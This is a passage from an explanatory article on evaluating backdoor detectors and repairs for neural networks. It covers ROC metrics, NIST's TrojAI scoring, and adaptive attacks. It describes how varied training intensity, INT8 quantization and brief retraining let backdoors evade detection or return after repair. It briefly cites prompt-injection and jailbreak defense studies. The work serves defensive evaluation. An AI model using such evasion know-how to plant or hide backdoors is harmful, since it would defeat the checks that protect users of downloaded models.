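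Their main example is an attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on an image is low. Against a CIFAR-10 network, it was right 60 per cent of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But of the 1 per cent of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20 per cent, and at an FPR of 0.1 per cent its TPR was zero. However, it could reliably recognise some non-members, the images on which the model's error was highest.

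Accuracy also ranked attacks wrongly. One older attack had an accuracy of 59.5 per cent but failed completely at low FPRs, where another with an accuracy of 53.5 per cent did better. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 0.1 or 0.001 per cent, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low end visible. Testers of biometric systems likewise publish curves that plot one error rate against the other.

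Later papers show the same disagreement between measures. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) tests attackers who lack examples of some classes.

In the paper, no method consistently has the highest AUROC on images. A method called RMIA scores higher than quantile regression on CIFAR-10, and the results on CIFAR-100 are inconclusive. At low FPRs, however, quantile regression performs best on every dataset. In *ImpMIA* (2025), an attack called GradNorm has a competitive AUROC but fails at very low FPRs, where even the better attack identifies only a few per cent of members. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports both AUROC and the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent.

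The attacks in these papers are mostly weak, so the papers are better evidence that AUROC can misrank methods than that a score of 0.95 can hide a failure. Privacy attackers and backdoor defenders also want a low FPR for different reasons. A privacy attacker wants to be certain about a few people and loses little by missing the rest. A backdoor defender wants a low FPR because there are many clean inputs, but each miss may be a successful attack.

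Partial AUROC is a compromise between a single point and the whole curve. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR, $\alpha$. Dividing by $\alpha$ turns it into the mean TPR over that range:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

For the equal-spread detector with an AUROC of 0.95, the mean TPR over FPRs from 0 to 1 per cent is about 37.5 per cent, while the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent is 50 per cent. A random detector has a mean TPR of 0.5 per cent over the same range. Some papers report the area without dividing it by the width of the FPR range, which gives 0.00375 for the equal-spread detector, so a reader needs to know which version a paper uses.

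*LeakBoost* (2026) uses partial AUROC and the TPR at low FPRs as its main measures and full AUROC as a supplement, on the grounds that an area is more stable than a single point. But partial AUROC is still an average, and it includes thresholds stricter than the one a user would choose. Both main measures also require a choice of $\alpha$, and researchers who choose it after seeing the curves can pick the value that favours their method.

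### Is precision-recall area better?

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) for every threshold, and many researchers prefer the area under it when positives are rare. The three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95 show why. These are approximate areas for two test sets, one with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs and one in which 1 per cent are triggered:

| Spread of triggered scores | AUROC | Precision-recall area, 50% triggered | Precision-recall area, 1% triggered |
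|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

When triggered inputs are rare, the three detectors have clearly different areas, which rank them in the same order as their performance at low FPRs. On the balanced test set, their areas are nearly the same.

One objection to the precision-recall area is that it depends on the share of anomalies in the test set. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports shares from 0.19 to 90 per cent in common benchmarks. Random scores get an area roughly equal to that share, or about 0.90 on the benchmark with 90 per cent anomalies. In MVTec AD, 73 per cent of the test images show a defect, whereas Wheat and colleagues list a real production line where 0.6 per cent of the items were defective. A precision-recall area calculated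 on MVTec AD therefore measures performance when most items are defective.

Hermary and colleagues consider the area under the precision-recall curve useful if readers take the proportion of anomalies into account, because AUROC does not reflect the absolute number of false alarms. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because the proportion of positives in real use is often unknown. The choice of measure does not affect the ranking when one detector has a lower FPR than another at every TPR, because that detector also has higher precision at every recall and so ranks first by both areas. The two areas can rank detectors differently only when the ROC curves cross, and then which detector is better depends on the operating point.

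The area under the precision-recall curve is a better summary than AUROC when the test set has the same base rate as the intended use, but few backdoor benchmarks can guarantee this. A TPR and FPR at a stated threshold are more useful, because readers can combine them with their own base rate to calculate precision, which they can't do with either area.

### How many clean samples does a low FPR need?

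A tester who wants to claim a low FPR needs many clean samples. If the true FPR were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 3,000 independent clean inputs would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If a detector raises no false alarms on about 3,000 clean inputs, we can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its FPR is at most 0.1 per cent. More generally, no false alarms in $n$ clean inputs supports an FPR of at most about $3/n$ at the same confidence. If there is one false alarm, the 0.1 per cent claim requires about 4,700 inputs. The FPR of 0.005 per cent from the base-rate example would require 60,000 inputs with no false alarms, which is six times the size of CIFAR-10's test set.

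Researchers who calculate $d'$ run into the same limit, because the formula gives no finite value when the FPR is zero. Wixted describes the usual correction, which replaces the count of zero false alarms with half a false alarm. For 3,000 clean inputs, that gives an FPR of 0.017 per cent. This estimate is convenient, but it is only a sixth of the lowest rate that the data can rule out.

A TPR measured at a low FPR is also uncertain, even with unlimited triggered inputs. With 10,000 clean images, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1 per cent depends on the ten highest clean scores, and its true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. For the equal-spread detector with an AUROC of 0.95, the measured TPR could then range from 17 to 28 per cent.

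The samples also have to be independent and resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use. Three thousand consecutive frames from one camera provide much less evidence than frames from 3,000 separate scenes.

If a detector that judges whole models raises no false alarms on 100 clean models, the test supports an FPR of at most 3 per cent. Supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. All of TrojAI's test rounds together had fewer than 10,000 clean models, spread over very different tasks. AUROC, TrojAI's main measure, can be estimated reasonably well from far fewer models, but it can't be converted into evidence about an FPR that the test was too small to measure.

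## What did the US government's TrojAI program learn about its own scores?

TrojAI's organisers did not start with AUROC. In the early rounds they ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which compares the probability that a detector assigns to each model with the truth. If $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ contains a backdoor, and $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the score over $N$ models is

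$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Lower is better. Answering 0.5 for every model gives 0.69, and the organisers' target for those rounds was half of that, 0.345.

The penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Rating a clean model at 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, rating it at 0.999 adds 6.9, and rating it at 1 makes the whole score infinite. Suppose a detector classifies 90 of 100 models correctly and always answers either 0.999 or 0.001. Its cross-entropy is 0.69, the same as for guessing. Replacing those answers with 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the score to 0.33, which meets the target, although the detector still makes the same ten mistakes.

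The teams soon worked this out. Reese and colleagues describe how they clipped extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time on calibration, which means adjusting the outputs so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the models rated at 0.7 have a backdoor. Many early detectors were already fairly accurate at a threshold of 0.5, but cross-entropy obscured this. The organisers therefore switched to AUROC, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

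The switch is also justified because about half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, so a probability calibrated for TrojAI is wrong almost everywhere else. Evidence that justifies a probability of 90 per cent in the test justifies only 8 per cent where one model in a hundred has a backdoor.

But someone who has downloaded a single model has nothing to rank it against. The detector gives them one number, perhaps 0.7, and AUROC doesn't provide a threshold for deciding whether to use the model. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, lists cross-entropy with its confidence interval, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), AUROC and running time. Readers could therefore check calibration, but the leaderboard had no column for TPR or FPR. Neither headline score shows how many clean models a detector would reject.

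### One method, seven rounds

Putting the two measures side by side shows some of what the switch hides. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed summary statistics of each network's weights, such as their extremes and norms, and trained an ordinary classifier to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, instead used the individual weights and looked for a linear boundary between the two groups. Neither method runs the network it classifies. The table gives both teams' results, with Huster and colleagues' basic version in the last two columns.

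| Round | ICSI: AUROC | ICSI: cross-entropy | Linear: AUROC | Linear: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | – | – |
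| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | – | – |

ICSI's mean AUROC is 0.91, and its mean cross-entropy of 0.33 would meet the early target. But in round 18 its probabilities were worse than answering 0.5 every time. Reese and colleagues attribute ICSI's high cross-entropies to occasional mistakes made with great confidence. In round 16 the linear method ranked the models well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its probabilities were no better than a constant 0.5. Huster and colleagues call cross-entropy the stricter measure because it tests calibration as well as separation.

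The task alone doesn't explain the failures. The linear method had an AUROC of 0.96 in an earlier object-detection round but 0.52 in round 13. The best detector from another team reached 0.93 in round 13, so the backdoors in that round were detectable by other methods.

Some of these figures are also imprecise. Round 18 had only 48 test models. If half had backdoors, the usual 95 per cent interval around an AUROC of 0.72 runs from about 0.57 to 0.87. Teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, and the leaderboard showed each team's best entry, so repeated submissions could raise a team's score by luck. Reese and colleagues checked for this effect in round 4 by also running detectors on the holdout set. Several detectors did much better on their training models than on the hidden ones, but results on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so in that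 round at least, the teams had not tuned their detectors to the test.

### Moving a detector to another round

NIST's staff also ran the detectors submitted to each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, so this was a mild test of generality. ARM-UCSD's detectors did well on round 3, which the team had built them for, but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 detectors did well on that round but not on the two earlier ones. A third team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, improved over the rounds. Its round 2 detectors failed on round 4, but some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and passably on round 3.

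The comparison used cross-entropy, so it can't show whether a detector stopped separating clean from backdoored models or still ranked them correctly but with probabilities that had drifted. The second problem might be easy to fix with new training data. AUROC would have distinguished the two failures, so it is worth reporting both metrics.

Each detector was built for one kind of task, so nobody could run an image detector on language models. NIST warns on the leaderboard that each score applies only to its dataset and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

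### Triggers that good detectors missed

For a finer breakdown, Reese and colleagues took the detectors that had done well in a round, normally those with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, and asked which models they got wrong. They fitted a decision tree to each detector's right and wrong verdicts, using the settings with which NIST had built the models, and measured how much each setting contributed. These are three of the largest differences by type of trigger:

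| Round | Mean AUROC of the detectors | Trigger type | Correct on models with it (%) | Correct on all other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, finding names in text | 0.90 | "word1" | 47 | 90 |
| 9, mixed language tasks | 0.88 | "NERPhrase" | 32 | 86 |
| 10, object detection | 0.91 | misclassification | 67 | 89 |

Every model with one of these triggers is backdoored, so the fourth column is a true positive rate (TPR). In round 9, detectors with a respectable average AUROC missed two thirds of the models with one type of phrase trigger, so an attacker who knew this would use that type.

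The published margins of error for these figures are too narrow. The margin for the 32 per cent is 4.5 points, which assumes that 414 verdicts were independent. But those verdicts came from 25 detectors judging only about 17 models, and detectors tend to misjudge the same models. If the detectors all agreed on every model, the margin would be about 22 points. The 54-point gap is large enough to be credible even with that wider margin, and so is the gap in round 7, where 48 models had the trigger. Other findings rest on too few models. In a reinforcement-learning round, the detectors were right only 29 per cent of the time about one trigger pattern, but that figure comes from 17 detectors judging a single model.

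Averaging over teams can also hide a weakness. In round 11, which tested detectors on image classifiers, the detectors as a group showed little sensitivity to network architecture. But detectors from one team, Perspecta-IUB, correctly classified 95 per cent of the ResNet-50 networks and only 67 per cent of the MobileNet ones.

Few of the patterns held across rounds. Detectors often did worse on models with few classes, and the way a model had been trained often mattered, but the direction varied. Less accurate models were harder to judge in round 4, while more accurate ones were harder in round 11. One difficulty is that each round covers little of the range of possible models. Reese and colleagues count about 900 million combinations of settings for round 4, and they could examine only around 300. The organisers also did not control the amount of fog and rain in that round's images, so nobody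 could tell whether bad weather made backdoors harder to find. By round 11 they controlled both, and the effect was small, at two or three points of accuracy.

The analysis has no breakdown of what made backdoors hard to detect in the October 2024 round on instruction-tuned language models, where it would now be most useful. Every detector in that round had an AUROC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, so none was good enough to analyse.

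### What counts as clean, and what counts as backdoored?

All these scores depend on labels that record which models NIST poisoned, but a network can acquire something very like a backdoor without an attacker. If nearly all the cows in its training images stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and warn that an attacker may be able to exploit them.

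When a detector flags a model for a shortcut of this kind, the program scores the flag as a false alarm. That score is right for a user who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, but the flag may be correct for a user who wants to know whether the model is safe to deploy. Some of the program's detection methods proved useful for finding such flaws.

False alarms were a problem throughout the program, often because a detector had mistaken ordinary misclassification for a backdoor. To reduce the confusion, the testers trained their models to be as accurate as possible and to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that has no backdoor. This made the test a fairer measure of backdoor detection, but the clean models were also more accurate and robust than many that a user would download. A detector's FPR could well be higher on those downloaded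 models. In one language round, some models labeled clean had been poisoned, and Reese and colleagues left that round out of their analysis.

The program selected its backdoored models too. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a catalogue entry for models that the program trained but did not use in its rounds, reports that some missed the required accuracy or ASR. AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, reports that Reese, the program's manager, said the focus was on reliable triggers and estimated the ASR of some test models at 90 to 95 per cent. Most of the detection results therefore concern backdoors that nearly always work.

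It is unclear whether weaker backdoors are harder to detect. In round 9, detectors caught 90 per cent of the backdoored models that scored at least 98.8 per cent on their poisoned test data, and 72 per cent of the others. That score is probably a rough guide to how reliably the backdoor works, so weaker backdoors seem to have been harder to detect. The pattern reversed in round 13, when detectors caught 91 per cent of the models with lower scores on poisoned data and 72 per cent of those with higher scores.

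A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If each attempt succeeds half the time and failures are independent, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Fidelity, and what doing nothing scores

For the rounds that tested repairs, TrojAI's organisers devised a composite rating of their own, called Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

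For language models, accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Fidelity improves on DER in two ways. It multiplies its two parts instead of adding them, so a repair that leaves the backdoor untouched scores 0 on a backdoored model, however well it preserves accuracy. It also uses the relative drop in ASR, which gives full credit for removing a weak backdoor.

Averaging the scores over models gives credit for doing nothing. A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so the organisers set the first part of its score to 1, and a repair that leaves the model unchanged scores 1. A method that changes no models in a round therefore gets an average score equal to the share of clean models in that round.

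NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a repair round with 21 test models. The backdoors had an initial ASR of roughly 50, 80 or 95 per cent. The leaderboard gives average MMLU scores for the backdoored models, the clean models and all models together. These averages are possible only if 12 models are backdoored and 9 are clean, so leaving every model unchanged would score 9/21, or 0.43. The first four rows below are leaderboard entries. The last two are calculations that assume an average initial ASR of 75 per cent and an initial MMLU score of 59 per cent, which is close to the highest on the leaderboard.

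| Entry | ASR left (%) | MMLU, backdoored models (%) | MMLU, clean models (%) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66 | 58 | 58 | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 59 | 53 | 51 | 0.51 |
| Third highest | 76 | 59 | 59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest ASR | 41 | 25 | 25 | 0.30 |
| No repair | 75 | 59 | 59 | 0.43 |
| Backdoors gone, models ruined | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0.42 |

The winning repair scored 0.52, but most of that came from leaving the clean models alone. On the 12 backdoored models, its Fidelity was only about 0.18, and the backdoors still worked two times in three. The third entry, which has the same name as the sample code that NIST gives participants, left the average ASR about where it probably began.

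The last two rows show that a repair that does nothing gets nearly the same Fidelity score as one that destroys every model. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a ruined model still answers about 25 per cent correctly by guessing, which is 42 per cent of the original score. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies would reduce the last row to zero.

Including clean models in the test is sensible, but averaging their scores with those of the backdoored models affects the ranking. On the backdoored models alone, the runner-up's Fidelity was about 0.24, ahead of the winner's 0.18. The runner-up finished second because it did more harm to the clean models. A separate average for each group would have shown both its lead on the backdoored models and the harm it did to the clean ones.

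An earlier repair round, on image classifiers, produced another Fidelity of 0.52. A simple weight-pruning method cut the ASR to 24 per cent but left accuracy at 71 per cent on backdoored models and 51 per cent on clean ones. In the same round, a method that corrects the network's activations when an input looks suspicious reached 0.97, with an ASR of 7 per cent and accuracies of 96 per cent on backdoored models and 98 per cent on clean ones. A Fidelity that high is informative, because a product can be close to 1 only if both its factors are. A middling Fidelity could mean that the backdoor still works, that the model is damaged or, once clean models are included in the average, that the method made almost no repair.

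The organisers printed the separate columns next to Fidelity, so readers can recover these differences. Reese and colleagues write that the end user has to decide what level of ASR and what loss of accuracy are acceptable. A user who would accept an ASR of at most 5 per cent would have rejected every repair on the language-model leaderboard, where the lowest ASR was 41 per cent.

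## Does a good score survive an attacker who changes the attack?

TrojAI and BackdoorBench fixed the attacks before scoring the defenses. But once a defense is public, a real attacker can study it and try it out before deciding which backdoor to plant.

### The value of moving last

Suppose there are two detectors and two ways of planting a backdoor, and each detector catches these shares of the backdoored models:

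| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 95% | 20% |
| Detector Y | 30% | 90% |

A defender who sees the attack first can pick the right detector and catch at least 90 per cent. If the attacker sees the detector first, the defender can do no better than Y, which catches 30 per cent. With $v(d,a)$ as the share of attack $a$ that defense $d$ stops, the general rule is

$$\max_d \min_a v(d,a) \;\le\; \min_a \max_d v(d,a)$$

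The left side is 30 per cent here and the right side is 90. The right side describes the situation of researchers who choose and tune a defense on a published list of attacks, while the left side may describe that of their users. Running both detectors would catch at least 90 per cent of either attack, but it would also produce both sets of false alarms, and the attacker could then look for a third attack.

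A similar rule applies to one finished defense. Let $B$ be the attacks in the benchmark and $A$ all the attacks open to the attacker. If $A$ includes everything in $B$, then

$$\min_{a\in A} v(d,a) \;\le\; \min_{a\in B} v(d,a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{a\in B} v(d,a)$$

Apart from sampling error, the defense therefore can't do better against an informed attacker than its worst-case or average score on the benchmark, and it may do worse than both.

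The size of the gap depends on the attacker's knowledge, access and budget. In the example, if the defender chooses at random, running X 44 per cent of the time and Y otherwise, and the attacker can't find out which is running, either attack has a 59 per cent chance of being detected instead of 30 per cent.

An attacker's access determines which attacks they can use and whether they can test them against a detector in advance. Someone who uploads a finished model to a public repository controls all of its training and can run any published detector on it first. If the attacker can only slip pictures into another company's training data, they control much less and may never see the detector's output.

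The number of variants an attacker can test matters because only one needs to succeed. If 5 per cent of an attack's possible variants evade a detector, and the attacker tests $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one that works is $1 - 0.95^n$. This chance is 40 per cent for ten variants and 92 per cent for fifty.

A defense's worst result on the benchmark is close to its real performance against an attacker who has few options and can't test attacks against the defense first, or who acted before the defense existed. The same score may be fairly accurate for backdoors already in a repository but much too high for those planted next year.

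### The same triggers with different training

Fairly small changes to an attack can undo a good score. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) kept the tasks and triggers the same and varied how intensively a model learned the backdoor. Ordinary training used typical benchmark settings and stopped once the backdoor worked. Conservative training was gentler and stopped at the same point. Aggressive training continued long after the backdoor worked.

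The main experiments used RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, trained either to recognise hate speech or to classify text as positive or negative. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. In every group of backdoored models, average accuracy on clean text was within two points of a clean model's and the average ASR was at least 74 per cent, so an attacker could have used any of them.

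Two of the detectors, DBS and PICCOLO, search for text that pushes the model towards a particular answer. The third, Meta Classifier, learns from 100 sample models to recognise backdoored models by statistics of their weights. On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's round 9, DBS caught 69 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean ones. PICCOLO caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 4 per cent, while Meta Classifier caught 69 per cent and wrongly flagged none.

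The table gives the share of the new backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers. The last column, calculated from the published results, uses the lowest of the three rates for each trigger. This is the detection rate an attacker would face if they chose how to train the model after seeing the detector.

| Task and detector | Ordinary (%) | Conservative (%) | Aggressive (%) | Attacker chooses (%) |
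|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DBS | 90 | 57 | 43 | 43 |
| Hate speech, PICCOLO | 62 | 40 | 53 | 33 |
| Hate speech, Meta Classifier | 100 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment, DBS | 60 | 37 | 24 | 19 |
| Sentiment, PICCOLO | 2 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Sentiment, Meta Classifier | 50 | 73 | 33 | 24 |
| Mean | 61 | 48 | 31 | 20 |

Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. At least one of them did so in 15 combinations, and in the other three the detector had caught at most 5 per cent to begin with. Aggressive training had the larger effect. It cut detection by more than 20 points in ten combinations, compared with six for conservative training.

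Neither kind of training evaded detection in every case. PICCOLO caught 5 per cent of the sentiment models with a word trigger after ordinary training and 93 per cent after aggressive training. DBS caught at least 90 per cent of the hate-speech models with a word trigger, regardless of training. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a single rare word being easy to find.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The rates for ordinary and conservative training are all multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 models per combination. With that many models, the lowest of three measured rates would be at most about 10 points too low on average if the true rates were equal, and the drop from 61 to 20 per cent is much larger than that.

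Meta Classifier fell from 100 per cent to zero because aggressive training pushed the weights far outside the range of its sample models, which came from TrojAI's default settings. For the search-based detectors, aggressive training left little to guide the search towards the true trigger, while conservative training made the trigger's signal too weak to stand out even if the search reached it.

The pattern was much the same on other networks. The only generative model in the study was Llama 3.2 1B, where a version of Meta Classifier caught 77 per cent of backdoored models after ordinary training, 17 per cent after conservative training and 7 per cent after aggressive training. On RoBERTa-Large, aggressive training cut Meta Classifier's detection rate from 100 per cent to zero, while DBS's rate was almost unchanged, going from 44 per cent to 47.

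These rates cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how many false alarms a defender would have to accept to restore detection. The test was also mild. Yan and colleagues didn't tailor any backdoor to a particular detector, so even the 20 per cent is an optimistic bound. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on more varied models. Such training would probably help Meta Classifier against these backdoors, but the attacker could then adapt to the new version.

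### Detection after compression

A detector can also fail after quantization, which stores a network's weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Companies often do this to save memory and time. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five detection methods on two networks with BadNets backdoors, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on GTSRB. At full precision, 2 of the 10 tests found the backdoor. After INT8 quantization, none did, although the backdoors still worked on more than 99 per cent of triggered images.

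Their abstract says that INT8 reduces the detection rate of all five methods to zero, but four of the five had found nothing at full precision either. The only change was that Neural Cleanse, which searches for suspiciously small triggers, stopped detecting the backdoor in two networks. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the attacker's class had a trigger size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. On the INT8 network, every class had a trigger size of 27.9, so the attacker's class no longer stood out.

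Pandey and Ye blame the coarser weights, which they think leave the search without useful directions to follow. Coarseness alone is an unlikely cause, however, because Neural Cleanse still found the GTSRB backdoor with simulated 4-bit weights, which are coarser than INT8. The simulation rounded the weights but did its calculations in ordinary floating point, so the problem may lie in running the search on integer arithmetic. (Neural Cleanse did miss the backdoor in the 4-bit CIFAR-10 network, but rounding had damaged that network badly, cutting its clean accuracy from 90.8 to 52.7 per cent.)

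Pandey and Ye recommend scanning the full-precision model before compressing it. That works only if the defender has the full-precision model, and an attacker can release just the INT8 version. A defender might then try converting the weights back to floating point before scanning. The evidence covers one attack and one network design, but *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) had already reported that two other detectors, ABS and MNTD, failed on quantized models. It suggests they failed because they were designed for 32-bit models.

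### Backdoors that return after repair

The ASR after a repair is also a score on a fixed attack, since it measures only how well the original trigger works on the repaired model as it stands. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repairs had removed the backdoor. They applied five repairs to backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, and all five achieved a very low ASR. They then trained the repaired networks briefly on data that included a few triggered examples.

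The backdoors came back quickly. Average ASR rose to about 82 per cent in networks repaired with ANP and about 85 per cent in those repaired with a fine-tuning method called FST. Control networks that had never contained a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the brief exposure wasn't enough to plant a new one. A second control group, repaired using the real trigger with correct labels, also kept a low ASR. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, its average rose only from 1.3 to 2.2 per cent. Few defenders know the trigger, but this result shows that a more durable repair is possible.

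A repaired model can be vulnerable even if its owner never retrains it. Min and colleagues also tested specially altered inputs, leaving the repaired model's weights unchanged. These inputs raised the ASR by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean networks. Preparing them required a retrained copy of the repaired model, which an outsider may not have. Inputs prepared for one repair and used against the others produced an average ASR of 32 per cent. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) likewise found that the original backdoors lay dormant in repaired models and that an attacker who could only query a model could reactivate them. DER scores such a repair as if it had completely removed the backdoor.

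Min and colleagues also propose a repair, PAM, which withstands the retraining much better. After retraining, the average ASR was between 3.7 and 5 per cent on CIFAR-10, 1 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 7.5 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. These averages hide a weaker result against one attack, SSBA, which reached 14 per cent in two of the six test settings. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points in most of the CIFAR-10 settings and by 5 on Tiny ImageNet. They designed PAM to pass this retraining test, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

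### How often do authors test for this?

Abad and colleagues found that about 58 per cent of the 183 defense papers they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defense and chooses the attack accordingly. The share was about 55 per cent at AI conferences and 67 per cent at security conferences. They write in the introduction that authors almost never test against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The figures are better evidence because they come from a manual review of every paper, but they don't show how hard authors tried to defeat their own defenses.

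The details of such a test can matter as much as its presence. *DEFUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to detect triggered images, reports that an adaptive attack lowered its AUROC to 0.78 and that adding random noise to the altered images restored it to 0.90. A second adaptive attack, on the training data, had little effect. The detector did not collapse, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the added noise. The 0.78 is therefore the better guide to performance against an informed attacker, though it is also an optimistic bound.

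In machine-learning security more broadly, informed attackers have repeatedly broken published defenses that had looked strong on fixed tests, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts.

### Cost, comparability and limited aims

Adaptive tests take more work than running a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defenses for language models, acknowledges this but argues that the difficulty makes the tests more important. It also found that people are often better attackers than automated methods, so testers can't rely on automated attacks alone. Testing backdoor defenses takes even more work because trying a new variant usually means training a new model. Yan and colleagues used only a small version of Llama because their test needed hundreds of models.

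Even a partial test that takes little effort may bring the bound closer to the true value. Yan and colleagues exposed large weaknesses without inventing a new kind of attack.

Standardising adaptive tests is harder, because the best attack differs from one defense to the next. Testers can instead fix what the attacker knows and can access, much as biometric testers grade attacks by the effort they require. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does this for AI agents that browse the web. Its attacker knows the defense's design and decision rules but has no access to its weights, and gets up to ten rounds of queries. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a written protocol that specifies the defenses, the attacker, the metrics and what each possible outcome would mean.

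*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests defenses against both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same tasks. The attacks are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. For each defense, the paper reports the most successful attack of each kind. The defenses that did best against fixed attacks had attack success rates of up to 50 per cent against adaptive ones.

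Rules for adaptive tests make them repeatable, but attackers still differ in skill. An expert may find an attack in ten rounds that a novice would miss in a hundred, so a low adaptive ASR partly reflects the attacker's skill. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its nine completed adaptive tests do not establish robustness to every strategy within the same limits. It recommends specifying the attacker's information and budget in advance and keeping failed runs in the record.

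Authors can fairly object when someone breaks their defense with an attack it was never meant to stop. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tested defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safety rules. It describes its test as harder than those in the original papers and says its results do not correct those papers. It also discloses that it could not test one defense adaptively within its budget.

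The objection is about which attacks belong in $A$. A repair doesn't have to pass Min and colleagues' retraining test if the repaired models will never be retrained, and a scanner that checks only old uploads doesn't have to stop attackers who read its code later. Both may be worth using, because many attackers are careless or poorly informed. But researchers who propose such defenses have to say which attackers they have in mind, and a user who faces more capable ones can't rely on the score.

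## How does biometrics report attacks on its detectors?

Testers of face, fingerprint and iris recognition also contend with opponents who choose their attacks. An attacker can try to unlock someone's phone by showing the camera a printed photo or a video of the owner, or by wearing a silicone mask. Testers call these presentation attacks because the attacker presents something false to the sensor. Some attackers want to pass as a particular person, while others only want to avoid recognition, for example at a casino. A presentation attack detector is designed to distinguish these attacks from genuine attempts.

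Detecting attacks on biometric systems resembles detecting backdoors. Attackers can choose among distinct kinds of attack, and a detector that catches one kind may miss another. Most people in front of the camera are genuine, and a false alarm makes them try again or wait for staff.

### A separate error rate for each kind of attack

The international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It groups the objects that attackers use into species. A species contains objects made by the same method but copied from different people, such as a set of fake fingerprints made from one gelatin recipe. For each species $s$, the tester calculates the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):

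$$\text{APCER}_s = \frac{\text{attacks of species } s \text{ classified as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of species } s}$$

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) covers genuine users:

$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine attempts classified as attacks}}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

APCER is therefore 1 minus the TPR for one kind of attack, and BPCER is the FPR.

ISO also defines a summary, which takes the most successful species within a given attack potential. Attack potential measures what an attacker can do with their knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. If $S_{AP}$ is the set of tested species within that potential, then

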